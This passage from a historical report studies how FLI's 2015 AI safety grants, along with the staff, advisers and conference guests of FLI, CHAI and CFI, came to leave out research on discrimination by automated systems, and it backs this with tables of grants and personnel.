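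Joan Pettifer, the invented scholar of credit scoring, could have applied under "validity". She would have had to argue that stopping a lender's program from turning down women was a first step towards controlling much more capable machines. That argument isn't far-fetched, but she might not have guessed that the reviewers would welcome it. Some real applicants complained that they could not tell which kinds of research were eligible.

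About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, and the Future of Life Institute (2015) invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. Expert reviewers assessed these confidentially, and a panel met in late June to make the final choice. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams, about one in eight of those that applied, would share about $7 million over three years.

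Musk's contribution to this round could not exceed $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought that FLI would otherwise have to reject promising proposals. The extra money also gave FLI more flexibility over when to pay grants. Musk's money had to be paid out in three equal yearly parts, so FLI would have had difficulty spending all of it if some of the winners wanted to finish in a year or two. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its contribution, although FLI might have funded some of them by reducing the other grants.

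Open Philanthropy also influenced which proposals won grants. Its adviser Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who now runs Anthropic, joined the review panel. In the first round he argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed without him. Ten of them reached the second round and four won grants. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to draft the research priorities, was closely involved in running the competition for FLI and later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.

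Some of the winners were close to FLI too. Russell and Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who worked on collective decisions, both sat on its scientific advisory board. Galef had welcomed Rossi to the board in the same newsletter in which he announced the competition. Russell and Rossi were prominent researchers who might well have won anyway, and outside experts had reviewed the proposals. But board members would have understood what FLI wanted much better than applicants who had first heard of FLI from the call for proposals.

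### What the 37 grants were for

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes every project. The table below puts each grant in one category, based on the main question the applicant proposed to answer and not on the applicant's other work. The exception is discrimination, which includes any grant whose applicant proposed to study unequal treatment of groups by an automated system, even as a minor topic. Value alignment includes projects on giving machines moral principles, overseeing them and keeping their goals stable as they learn. Accountability and law share a row because the only grant on either subject covered both.

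The shares of money are partly estimates. They use actual amounts for nine grants, which total about $2.66 million: those to the Oxford-Cambridge centre, Russell, Manuela Veloso, Peter Asaro and Katja Grace, and the four for conferences and education. The other 28 grants are each counted as about $155,000, an equal share of the rest of the $7 million.

| Subject | Grants | Recipients | Share of money |
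|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0 | None | 0% |
| Accountability and law | 1 | Asaro | 2% |
| Explanation of decisions | 1 | Veloso | 3% |
| Weapons | 1 | Roff | 2% |
| Value alignment | 12 | Christiano, Conitzer, Evans, Fallenstein, Herd, Ouyang, Rossi, Russell, Sotala, Steunebrink, Weld, Weller | 29% |
| Long-term strategy | 5 | Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman | 29% |
| Reliability and security | 9 | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Kumar, Li, Liang, Platzer, Rubinstein, Ziebart | 20% |
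| Economics and markets | 4 | Parkes, Vardi, Webb, Wellman | 8% |
| Research ethics, workshops and training | 4 | Salamon, Steinhardt, Wallach, Wooldridge | 8% |

Someone else might sort a few of these differently. For example, Ramana Kumar wanted to build software that a self-improving machine could use to reason about whether its next version would be safe, which could count as value alignment instead of reliability. The total is also slightly uncertain, because FLI's programme page now gives $6.5 million. Neither problem affects the first row.

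**Value alignment.** Russell and Owain Evans worked on inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Evans wanted to drop the assumption that people choose well, because they procrastinate and plan worse routes than Google Maps does. Paul Christiano proposed a system that does what its human operator would have done if she had been involved. Benja Fallenstein, at MIRI, studied machines that don't resist having their mistakes corrected.

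Four projects were about moral rules or concepts. Vincent Conitzer planned to build rights, roles and promises into a machine's decisions, and Rossi planned to add ethical principles to joint decisions by people and machines. Daniel Weld aimed to keep planning programs from causing harmful side effects. Kaj Sotala asked whether machines could learn moral concepts as people do. Long Ouyang worked on programs that infer what a user means from a few examples. Seth Herd and Bas Steunebrink studied whether a machine's goals would stay safe as it learned, and Adrian Weller proposed machines that police other machines.

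Conitzer came closest to addressing discrimination. He hoped that people would notice their own partiality by comparing their moral judgments with the machine's. But his proposal was about using machines to help correct bias in people, while fairness scholars were finding bias in the machines.

The Oxford-Cambridge centre led by Bostrom, which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the Strategic AI Research Centre, received $1.5 million from FLI. That is 21% of the $7 million, and nearly 13 times the grant for accountability. Bostrom proposed to develop policies that governments and companies could adopt before machines surpassed people in most fields, and he wrote that the centre would focus "explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI". FLI had reserved its centre grants for AI policy and forecasting, so applicants proposing a centre on fairness would have had to present it as a policy centre.

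The other four grants paid for forecasts and advice on priorities. Seth Baum planned to calculate the likelihood of different routes to superintelligence, and Selman planned to estimate how fast machines could improve once they had matched people. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how the field should divide its effort between near-term and long-term problems. He worried that researchers were "near-sighted" and would neglect the long term. Grace's project, AI Impacts, compared the computing power of brains and supercomputers. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) gives the grant for this work as $49,310.

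**Reliability and security.** Alex Aiken, André Platzer, Stefano Ermon and Kumar wanted stronger guarantees about how programs behave, including mathematical proofs. Platzer had already used his method to check a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Thomas Dietterich, Fuxin Li, Percy Liang and Brian Ziebart wanted systems to detect situations they could not handle reliably.

That second problem also applies to fairness. If a lender trains its program mostly on men's records, the program may make confident mistakes about women because it has too little data on them. Ziebart proposed making programs less confident about cases unlike those in their training data, which might help such a lender. But he described the problem in general terms and did not mention groups of people.

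Benjamin Rubinstein listed credit risk in lending among the uses of machine learning in which people have an incentive to cheat, and he proposed tools to test how easily they could do it. In his example the borrower harms the lender, whereas Pettifer would have studied how lenders harm borrowers.

**Economics and markets.** Michael Webb asked how to tax and redistribute income as machines take over more work. Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs. Wellman studied whether trading programs could destabilise financial markets. David Parkes applied economic theory to systems in which many machines with different owners interact. These grants follow FLI's research priorities quite closely, though Webb writes about "the less skilled" and not about race or gender, which the priorities mention.

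### The borderline cases

Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, received $200,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*. She wanted machines to explain their choices to their users and planned to work with mobile service robots and small drones. A person could ask a robot about its choice of action and then correct it. This is research on transparency, but this report does not count it as research on fairness or accountability because Veloso did not propose to ask whom a decision had harmed or who was responsible for it.

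Another funder, the Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, later supported a project that would have counted. It gave $135,000 to Finale Doshi-Velez's laboratory at Harvard for research on explanations that would have legal force in credit and bail decisions. The techniques may overlap with Veloso's, but a defendant refused bail needs an explanation she can use to challenge the decision.

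Veloso may also have met fairness scholars at the first AI Now symposium. According to FLI's list of grantees' activities, she attended a workshop in New York in July 2016 on the near-term social and economic effects of AI, run by the White House's science office and New York University. The city, month and subject match the symposium's, so it was very probably the same event.

Asaro, at The New School in New York, received $116,974, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents*. He proposed to work out who should be liable when a machine causes harm that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted. He planned to analyse ideas such as intention and culpability, survey existing law and write a book-length study with recommendations. Responsibility for automated decisions is half of this report's definition of fairness and accountability, so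 FLI funded research on accountability in 2015.

Asaro's examples were personal shopping assistants and self-driving cars, not courts or lenders, and the harms he named were to individuals and property. The New School's page *Peter Asaro* lists an article by him on predictive policing, a subject much closer to FAT/ML's. He published it in 2019, so it can't have been a reason for the grant, though the grant may have contributed to it.

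Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a research institute for ethics. He argued that people working on different parts of the problem often didn't know about each other, so they missed gaps in their own research and repeated each other's work. This describes AI safety and fairness research in 2015 fairly well. Wallach invited experts from "the various pertinent fields", and he could have included people from FAT/ML. His proposal doesn't mention discrimination, so the grant could count as engagement only if fairness scholars took part in the workshops.

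Weller, at Cambridge, planned a one-year study of AI systems that watch other AI systems and report bad behaviour. This resembles accountability only in that the systems are watched. Weller did not ask which person or company should answer for the behaviour, and neither did Michael Wooldridge in his Oxford project on a code of ethics for AI researchers. Wooldridge's examples were medicine, autonomous vehicles and automated trading. A code covering these might have addressed discrimination in medicine, but he did not propose that.

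On a very generous count, all five borderline grants could be classed as research on fairness or accountability, making up 14% of the grants and, on the same estimates, about 12% of the money. But none of the five applicants proposed to find out whether an automated system treated one group of people worse than another.

### What the refusals could hide

The list of winners does not show whom FLI turned down. Open Philanthropy saw the rejected proposals but said it could not share them. FLI may have received many good proposals on discrimination and chosen to fund none of them. Or it may have received none, because fairness scholars had not heard of the competition or did not think it was for them.

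Suppose three of the 300 applications concerned discrimination, and each had the average chance of success, about 12%. The chance that all three would fail is then about 67%, so the absence of a grant would mean very little. With twenty such applications, the chance that all would fail is only about 7%, and it would be reasonable to suspect that the reviewers did not want to fund the subject. Three seems more likely than twenty, since FAT/ML had met only once by early 2015.

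Some applicants also dropped out. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win, and Open Philanthropy thought this had put some strong teams off writing a long application. It suspected this was one reason why deep learning, then the most active area of AI research, was under-represented among the winners.

The grant titles may also make FLI's influence look greater than it was. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants in 2017, it became more concerned that researchers could describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. It also counted eight grants, 22% of the total, to people or organisations within effective altruism that would probably have pursued similar projects without FLI. In 2015 it had been pleased that the panel did not unduly favour either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field, and most of the grants went to people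 outside effective altruism.

FLI awarded its grants through a public competition. Leverhulme and Open Philanthropy instead each made a single large grant, to CFI and CHAI respectively, and knew from the proposals who would lead the centres, so there is no list of projects to count. The directors of both centres made decisions about fairness later, when they chose whom to hire.

### The money since 2017

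After the first round, $4 million of Musk's gift remained for the areas that looked most promising. In a later round, the Future of Life Institute highlighted projects on getting several AI systems to cooperate, discouraging a dangerous race between research groups, and understanding individuals' preferences. The last is closest to the problem of Ruth and Derek at the toll road, though it concerns differences between individuals rather than groups.

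In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, which draws on reporting by Politico. The gift was more than 66 times the size of Musk's. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $1.9 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on FLI.

Most of Buterin's money soon left FLI's accounts. FLI's tax filing for 2022, published by ProPublica, shows expenses of $379.0 million, a loss of $90.0 million on the sale of assets, and year-end net assets of $11.6 million. Pay made up about $2.1 million of the expenses, and most of the rest presumably went on grants or transfers to other organisations. InfluenceWatch gives FLI's income for 2023 as $624,714.

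Volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute in 2015. It spent $2.9 million on projects that year, according to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). It now has more than 20 full-time staff in the United States and Europe.

The university centres had more predictable incomes, but only for a time. Open Philanthropy's first grant covered CHAI until 2021, and the centre has needed new money since then. CFI's ten years of funding, counted from its opening, end in October 2026. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the length of the grant would help CFI offer researchers lasting careers, and that the centre would also try to raise longer-lasting funds.

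## Who led and staffed them, and where they came from

The people who founded, ran and advised FLI, CHAI and CFI up to the end of 2017 were mostly computer scientists, physicists and philosophers. None of those known to have held a post by then had come from research on discrimination by automated systems. CFI recruited more from the humanities than the other two did, mainly philosophers. Moritz Hardt, who organised the first FAT/ML workshop with Solon Barocas, has been affiliated with CHAI, but he probably joined around 2020.

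### FLI's founders and staff

Two of FLI's five founders were cosmologists, Tegmark at MIT and Aguirre at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They already ran a non-profit together, the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research on basic questions in physics. Tallinn had moved from software to investing and gave money to MIRI, FHI and others. The other two founders were younger researchers in Boston. Krakovna was writing a doctorate in statistics at Harvard, according to FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of biographies for the Puerto Rico conference. Chita-Tegmark had a background in education and philosophy and worked at an autism research centre at Boston University.

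Krakovna had the closest training to AI research. By the time of Asilomar, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), she had finished a thesis on interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, and become a safety researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Joan Pettifer would have wanted a lender to use an interpretable model, because she could then have seen why it turned women down. But Krakovna's biography doesn't mention anyone harmed by a model, so her thesis is a borderline case, like Veloso's talking robots.

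FLI's early staff had more varied careers. Richard Mallah had worked on risk management systems at the investment firm BlackRock during the financial crisis. In January 2015 he was running AI research at a software company, Cambridge Semantics, and two years later he was FLI's director of AI projects. János Kramár had a master's degree in statistics and had worked in algorithmic trading before he joined FLI as a researcher and event organiser.

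The other three explained FLI's work to the public or kept its projects running. Ariel Conn, who ran its digital media, had degrees in English, physics and geophysics and had been a science writer at a national laboratory. Tucker Davey interviewed FLI's grantees and wrote about their research. Lucas Perry, the project coordinator, had studied philosophy and spent time in a Buddhist monastery in Nepal.

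None of these ten people had a background in law, sociology or the study of discrimination. This may partly reflect how FLI recruited. A 2018 copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* describes FLI as a volunteer organisation that found helpers and younger scholars in the Boston area. People who volunteer for an institute devoted to the future of life are likely to worry about it already.

But some fairness scholars did work in Boston, near FLI's volunteers. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, found in a 2013 study that online searches for names given mostly to Black children brought up more advertisements suggesting that the person had been arrested. By January 2017, Kate Crawford of AI Now was a visiting professor at the Center for Civic Media at MIT, where Tegmark also had a post.

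### FLI's advisory board

FLI could have added a fairness scholar to its scientific advisory board without paying her a salary. According to Wikipedia, the board had 14 members in 2017, 13 men and one woman. Wikipedia names eight of the men: Russell, Hawking, Musk, Wilczek, the biologist George Church, the cosmologist Saul Perlmutter and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman.

That count needs checking, because the sources the article cites for it date from 2014. AI Watch, a database of people in AI safety that Issa Rice and several contributors last updated in June 2024, has a second list. It doesn't mark which of FLI's people sat on the board, but five more men on it look like advisers: Bostrom, Brynjolfsson, Martin Rees, the physicist Alan Guth and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. That makes 13 men. The list also includes two women, Francesca Rossi and the astronomer Sandra Faber. Rossi's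 biography of January 2017 confirms that she was on the board. If Faber had left by then, the board had 14 members and Wikipedia's count was right.

On this reconstruction, the 14 included five physicists or astronomers, two computer scientists, two film actors, one philosopher (Bostrom) and one economist (Brynjolfsson). None was a lawyer or sociologist.

FLI presumably chose some of these advisers because they were famous. Alda chaired the launch event, and newspapers covered a letter because Hawking had signed it. Fairness scholars could not have brought FLI much publicity in 2014, when few people outside their field knew of them. By 2017 some of them were well known, and an institute that wanted advice on present-day harms could have asked them.

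Two advisers had interests close to fairness. Brynjolfsson studied how digital technology affects the economy, and the only sentence on race and gender in FLI's research priorities is about that subject. Rossi co-chaired a committee on AI and ethics at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. She and Mallah also sat on the executive committee of an ethics initiative run by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. These roles gave FLI regular contact with people outside AI safety who thought about the ethics of machines, though neither biography records whether discrimination came up.

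### CHAI's investigators

Open Philanthropy named Russell and seven other professors when it funded CHAI. Four of the eight were at Berkeley, two at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan.

| Investigator | University | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | AI; theory of rational decisions |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Machine learning for robots |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Robots that work with people |
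| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley | Psychology; mathematical models of thinking |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Automated reasoning and planning |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Reasoning about knowledge and uncertainty |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Markets and game theory |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan | Reinforcement learning |

Seven of them were computer scientists who had built their careers in mainstream AI. Abbeel, for example, had taught a helicopter to do aerobatics that only exceptional human pilots can manage, and he spent part of 2016 and 2017 at OpenAI. Among the eight, Halpern did the research closest to accountability. He had worked on formal definitions of responsibility and blame but had not studied lenders or courts.

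Griffiths, a psychologist, was the only one who was not a computer scientist. His field was clearly relevant to CHAI, because a car that learns from Ruth's choice of toll roads has to allow for her mistakes, and psychologists know a good deal about people's mistakes. Griffiths compared people's actual behaviour with the ideal solution to the problem they face, and the car needs to do roughly the same.

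But an economist or sociologist would have been more likely to notice Derek, the neighbour who won't pay the toll because he has less money, and to ask how income affects what the car learns. CHAI accepts in a statement of its purpose that its task "inevitably includes elements from the social sciences", because what is beneficial depends on what people are like. At the start, CHAI drew those elements from psychology.

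### CHAI's first hires

CHAI began hiring a few months after it opened. Mark Nitzberg became executive director in February 2017, according to The Org's *Mark Nitzberg*. CHAI's *Our People* describes him as a former "stowaway student" at MIT who earned a doctorate in computer vision at Harvard in 1991. He then founded a company that made technology for people with poor sight. After an Amazon subsidiary bought the company, he ran computer vision products there.

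Andrew Critch came to CHAI from MIRI. He had a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, had traded stocks by algorithm at Jane Street, and had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit from the same community as LessWrong that teaches people to reason better. In January 2017 he was a research fellow at MIRI and a visiting postdoctoral researcher at CHAI. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* adds that MIRI gave him leave to help launch CHAI, and that he became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018.

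Three others joined CHAI in 2017. Karthika Mohan, who had studied causal inference under Judea Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles, came as a postdoctoral researcher. Causal inference is the study of how to tell from data whether one thing causes another, and fairness scholars use it to ask, for example, whether a woman would have got a loan if she had been a man. Mohan's biography lists causal inference and AI safety as her interests, but not fairness. Adam Gleave began a doctorate on how to specify rewards for learning systems. Rosie Campbell left the BBC's research department in October to become assistant director.

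### Fairness scholars among CHAI's affiliates

An affiliate usually works elsewhere and lends a centre her name and some of her time. The role is formal, the third step of engagement, but it can involve very little work. Rice lists 122 people under CHAI, including affiliates and students, and Hardt is one of them.

The list has no dates, but it runs roughly from the newest arrivals to the oldest, with most of the founding investigators near the end. Hardt's name appears next to those of Brian Christian, Nika Haghtalab and Rediet Abebe, all three of whom CHAI welcomed as new affiliates in August 2020 (CHAI, 2020). This is weak evidence that Hardt joined at about the same time. If so, CHAI gave a formal role to a founder of FAT/ML about four years after CHAI opened.

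Abebe arrived at CHAI after 2017. She applied research on algorithms and networks to social justice, and had co-founded Black in AI and Mechanism Design for Social Good, two initiatives to improve opportunities for underserved communities. Her arrival is good evidence that CHAI later engaged people who worked on inequality, but not that it did so in 2014–2017.

Marion Fourcade, a sociologist at Berkeley, is harder to classify. She had written about how credit scores sort people into groups with different prospects, a subject quite close to Pettifer's. Rice puts her in an older part of the list, near Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's students in the centre's first years, so she may have joined by the end of 2017. It is also debatable whether she counts as a fairness scholar, since she studied classification by markets in general and not only by machines. If she had joined by then and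 does count, CHAI had reached the third step with one scholar.

The same part of the list includes Charis Thompson, who studied science and gender, and the political scientist John Zysman. CHAI therefore looked beyond psychology to nearby colleagues in other fields at some point in its first few years.

### CFI's people

CFI had a core group of about 15 people when it opened in October 2016 and planned to hire 12 postdoctoral researchers. Price, its academic director, was a philosopher who had run a centre for the study of time at the University of Sydney. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, was the most senior computer scientist in the Cambridge group. Stephen Cave, the executive director, had been a policy adviser and diplomat at the British Foreign Office. He also had a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and had written a popular book about immortality.

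Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, coordinated one of the centre's first projects, on kinds of intelligence. She studied how apes communicate by gesture and whether animals can tell what others are thinking. Ó hÉigeartaigh led another, on policy and responsible innovation, while continuing to run CSER. Price was also CSER's academic director, so in January 2017 he and Ó hÉigeartaigh held senior posts at both Cambridge centres.

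The spokes had well-known leaders. Russell led Berkeley's, Bostrom led Oxford's, and Murray Shanahan, who worked on AI and robotics, led Imperial College's. The Future of Life Institute's *EVA Participant BIOS* (2017) lists Bostrom as still director of both FHI and the Strategic AI Research Centre in December 2017, so he probably had little time to manage a third group.

Adrian Weller's interests were closer to those of FAT/ML than anyone else's at CFI. He was an executive fellow of the centre and a machine learning researcher at Cambridge who had previously held senior positions in finance. His January 2017 biography lists interpretability, ethics and social policy among many other interests, including music. He would have suited the project on making algorithms transparent that CFI promised at its launch. His publications are better evidence than this list of whether he was a fairness scholar.

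### Did CFI hire further into the humanities?

CFI drew on a wider range of fields than the other two institutions. Rice lists 47 people under CFI, of whom about ten are philosophers. They include Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who has written about freedom and domination, and Anna Alexandrova, who studies how social scientists measure well-being. The list also includes David Runciman, a political theorist; Heather Roff, who wrote on autonomous weapons; and Kay Firth-Butterfield, who taught law.

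CFI also drew literary scholars. The Cambridge Faculty of English reports that two of its members, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for Global AI Narratives, a CFI project on how different cultures understand AI. They shared the grant with Cave and the anthropologist Beth Singler. The faculty's notice is undated, but the work probably began after 2017.

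This breadth was partly due to CFI's place in the School of Arts and Humanities. A sociologist of policing would have fitted in more easily there than at CHAI, where most of her colleagues would have been building robots. But the humanities are so broad that a scholar who studies stories about robots and one who studies risk scores in Florida may both work on AI and society without reading any of the same articles.

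Rice's lists for CFI and FLI don't include Barocas, Hardt, Crawford, Meredith Whittaker or danah boyd. Rice's data run to 2024, so they cover the whole period and several years after it. But the lists are incomplete. The CFI list omits Jess Whittlestone, who worked there on AI policy, so it could also have missed a fairness scholar.

### Disciplines and sex

The table below covers the founders, early staff, advisers and leaders of the three institutions. It leaves out later affiliates because most of their affiliations can't be dated.

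| Group | People | Women | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI founders | 5 | 2 | Cosmology (2), software, statistics, developmental psychology |
| FLI early staff | 5 | 1 | AI and statistics (2), writing and media (2), philosophy |
| FLI advisory board, 2017 | 14 | 1 | Physics and astronomy (5), computer science (2), film (2), biology, neuroscience, economics, philosophy, business |
| CHAI founding investigators | 8 | 1 | Computer science (7), psychology |
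| CFI directors, project leaders and spoke leaders | 9 | 1 | Philosophy (4), AI (4), technology policy |

The table covers 38 people, counting Russell and Bostrom once each, though Russell appears in three of these groups and Bostrom in two. Six of the 38 (16%) were women. At FLI, two of the five founders were women, but only one of the 14 advisers was.

Discipline probably explains contact with fairness scholars better than sex does. Computer scientists, of whom CHAI had seven, could meet Hardt at NIPS, where the first FAT/ML workshop took place. But much of the research on fairness came from other fields. Barocas had trained in media studies, and other fairness scholars worked in law or sociology. None of the 38 people in the table was a lawyer or a sociologist, so none would have come across those scholars in their ordinary work.

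### People with posts at several institutions

Some of these people also had formal roles at the older organisations. In the next table, "yes" means the person is known to have held the role by the end of 2017, and "undated" means Rice records the role without a date. The table includes advisory and former roles, but omits people with roles only at CSER, FHI and MIRI.

| Person | FLI | CHAI | CFI | CSER | FHI | MIRI |
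|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undated | | Undated |
| Nick Bostrom | Undated | | Yes | Undated | Yes | Undated |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes | | | Yes | | Undated |
| Max Tegmark | Yes | | | Undated | | Undated |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | | | Yes | Yes | Undated | |
| Martin Rees | Undated | | Undated | Yes | | |
| Daniel Dewey | Undated | | | | Yes | Undated |
| Huw Price | | | Yes | Yes | | |
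| Elon Musk | Yes | | | Yes | | |
| George Church | Yes | | | Yes | | |
| Stephen Hawking | Yes | | | Undated | | |
| János Kramár | Yes | | | | | Yes |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Yes | | | | | Undated |
| Francesca Rossi | Yes | | Undated | | | |
| Andrew Critch | | Yes | | | | Yes |
| Bart Selman | | Yes | | | | Undated |
| Murray Shanahan | | | Yes | Undated | | |
| Adrian Weller | | | Yes | Undated | | |
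| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | | | Undated | | Yes | |

Rice records a few more overlaps, but none of the roles can be dated. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has been connected with CHAI, CFI and CSER, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden with CFI and CSER. Several students and younger researchers moved between CHAI and FHI or MIRI, many of them after 2017. The database also has some errors. It seems to count one CHAI researcher twice, as Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes.

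Of the 19 people in the table, 12 had a role at CSER, 12 at FLI and nine at MIRI. Russell had roles at all three new institutions and was the only person in the table who linked CHAI to the other two. Without him, scholars known at FLI or CFI might have remained unknown at CHAI.

These posts show that information could pass between the institutions, but not that it did. If Price heard about Pettifer's study of lending at a CSER seminar in 2016, for example, he could have mentioned it at CFI the next morning without needing an introduction. The table doesn't show whether he would have remembered the study, or whether anyone at CFI would have acted on it. Advisory posts are even weaker evidence. Hawking had one at both FLI and CSER, and may never have discussed one institution's business with the other.

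People with several posts also do little to bring in outsiders. If the same few people sit on two boards, both boards hear about the same candidates. Pettifer would have had a better chance with an adviser who belonged to both an AI safety institute and a law school.

### How people came to the three institutions

Many of the people at FLI came from physics. Apart from the Tegmarks, the first two founders to work together had met through cosmology, and five of FLI's advisers were physicists or astronomers. Tegmark was still scientific director of the Foundational Questions Institute in 2017. CSER had a similar connection through Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. Cosmologists are used to thinking about billions of years, which may be why they considered humanity's long-term future reasonable to work on, but that habit would not have led them to study credit scores.

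Nearly everyone at CHAI and about half of CFI's leaders came from mainstream AI research. They knew each other from conferences, editorial boards and the AAAI, of which Russell, Selman, Wellman and Rossi were fellows. FLI's money may have strengthened these connections. Six of the 37 people who led its 2015 grants (Bostrom, Roff, Rossi, Russell, Veloso and Weller) also appear on Rice's list for CFI. Of all the backgrounds people brought to the three institutions, mainstream AI research was the closest to FAT/ML, since Hardt and his colleagues published in the same field.

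CFI's philosophers came from Cambridge and Oxford, and Price and Bostrom already had connections with CSER and FHI. Cave earned his doctorate at Cambridge before he joined the Foreign Office.

The rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, supplied staff as well as volunteers. Kramár was a visiting fellow for part of the summer of 2010 at the organisation that became MIRI. He organised two workshops for MIRI in Boston in 2014, the year he joined FLI. Jesse Galef, who wrote FLI's newsletter, also appears on Rice's list for MIRI. Critch is the clearest example of someone from this community on CHAI's staff.

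Effective altruism was close to the rationalist movement but had a different focus. Davey became a committed advocate of it after a summer working at a children's home in Honduras. Perry listed it among his interests, along with existential risk and transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Both joined FLI in junior posts. Neither effective altruism nor the rationalist movement appears in the biographies of Russell's fellow investigators at CHAI, or in those of Price, Cave and Halina at CFI.

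The three institutions were therefore not all simply products of effective altruism. The movement paid for most of CHAI, but the professors who ran it had made their careers elsewhere. At FLI, the movement's influence came through the people who answered emails, wrote articles and organised meetings. These jobs mattered more for contact with outsiders than their titles suggest, because they included thinking of people to invite.

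### Who leads them in 2026

FLI's founders still control it. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as chair. Tallinn, Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark are the other three directors, so the board consists of the five people who agreed to start the institute in early 2014. Mallah is still there as principal AI safety strategist. The staff have changed much more than the board. Twenty of the 34 people on the page, including Mallah, work on policy, and one of them is responsible for building coalitions with labour organisations.

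Russell still directs CHAI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stuart Russell*, and also directs Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. Nitzberg remains CHAI's executive director and has also been interim head of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI since October 2024. Critch is now a part-time researcher at CHAI and spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI.

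Four of CHAI's ten faculty members are now women. One of them, Emma Pierson, uses machine learning to study inequality and health care. In 2016, none of the centre's investigators worked on a comparable subject.

In 2023, Cambridge brought CFI and CSER together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity and made Cave its director.

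## Who attended their conferences

The Future of Life Institute published short biographies of the people at its first two large conferences, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. None of the 77 biographies from Puerto Rico mentions research on discrimination by automated systems or on responsibility for their decisions. Two of the 149 from Asilomar do, those of Kate Crawford of AI Now and Peter Asaro, who held FLI's grant for research on liability. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised the first AI Now symposium with Crawford, also attended. FLI had therefore begun to engage with both of AI Now's founders, by inviting them to a meeting, ten months before they turned it into an institute.

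### Counting the guests

The table below puts each person in one category. Anyone whose biography lists discrimination or responsibility for automated decisions as a research subject goes in the first row. Founders and staff of organisations focused on existential risk, AI safety or effective altruism, such as FLI, FHI, CSER and MIRI, go in the second. Everyone else is classified by their main job at the time, so Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, is under industry, not law. Industry also includes investors and two non-profit laboratories, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI.

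CHAI and CFI did not exist in January 2015, so a post at either does not affect a person's category. Russell, for example, counts as a university AI researcher at both conferences. A few biographies omit the person's employer, but the conference programmes and FLI's list of grants supply most of the missing employers.

| Category | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Share | Asilomar, 2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
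| Discrimination or accountability | 0 | 0% | 2 | 1% |
| Existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism | 20 | 26% | 33 | 22% |
| Industry | 24 | 31% | 45 | 30% |
| AI research outside industry | 20 | 26% | 36 | 24% |
| Economics | 4 | 5% | 3 | 2% |
| Law | 2 | 3% | 4 | 3% |
| Philosophy, psychology and social science | 4 | 5% | 13 | 9% |
| Governments, the United Nations and campaigns | 0 | 0% | 5 | 3% |
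| Other | 3 | 4% | 8 | 5% |
| **Total** | **77** | | **149** | |

Some people could have been classified differently. Four people at Asilomar worked elsewhere but were associates or advisers of FHI or MIRI. Moving them to the second row would raise its share from 22% to 25%. Viktoriya Krakovna is in that row because she co-founded FLI, though by 2017 she worked at DeepMind. James Manyika spoke about the economy in Puerto Rico but counts under industry because he was a director at McKinsey. Whittaker also counts under industry, because she ran a research group at Google and her biography doesn't mention discrimination or accountability. Moving her to the first row would raise its total to three people, or 2%.

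The lists are not complete either. Seven people named in the caption to the Puerto Rico photograph, including the writer Sam Harris, have no biography. Five people with biographies are not in the photograph, and some of them may not have attended. For Asilomar, nine people named in the photograph's caption or in the note of who is missing from it have no biography. They include Larry Page, a founder of Google, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell's student.

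AI researchers and people from industry or AI safety organisations made up 83% of the guests in Puerto Rico and 77% at Asilomar. At least 11 of the 24 industry guests in Puerto Rico and 17 of the 45 at Asilomar came from Google or DeepMind. Ten of the 33 people in the second row at Asilomar were founders or staff of FLI, which hosted the conference.

Forty-six of the 77 people with biographies from Puerto Rico also have one from Asilomar. The other 103 people with Asilomar biographies were newcomers, including Crawford, Asaro and Whittaker.

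### Puerto Rico, January 2015

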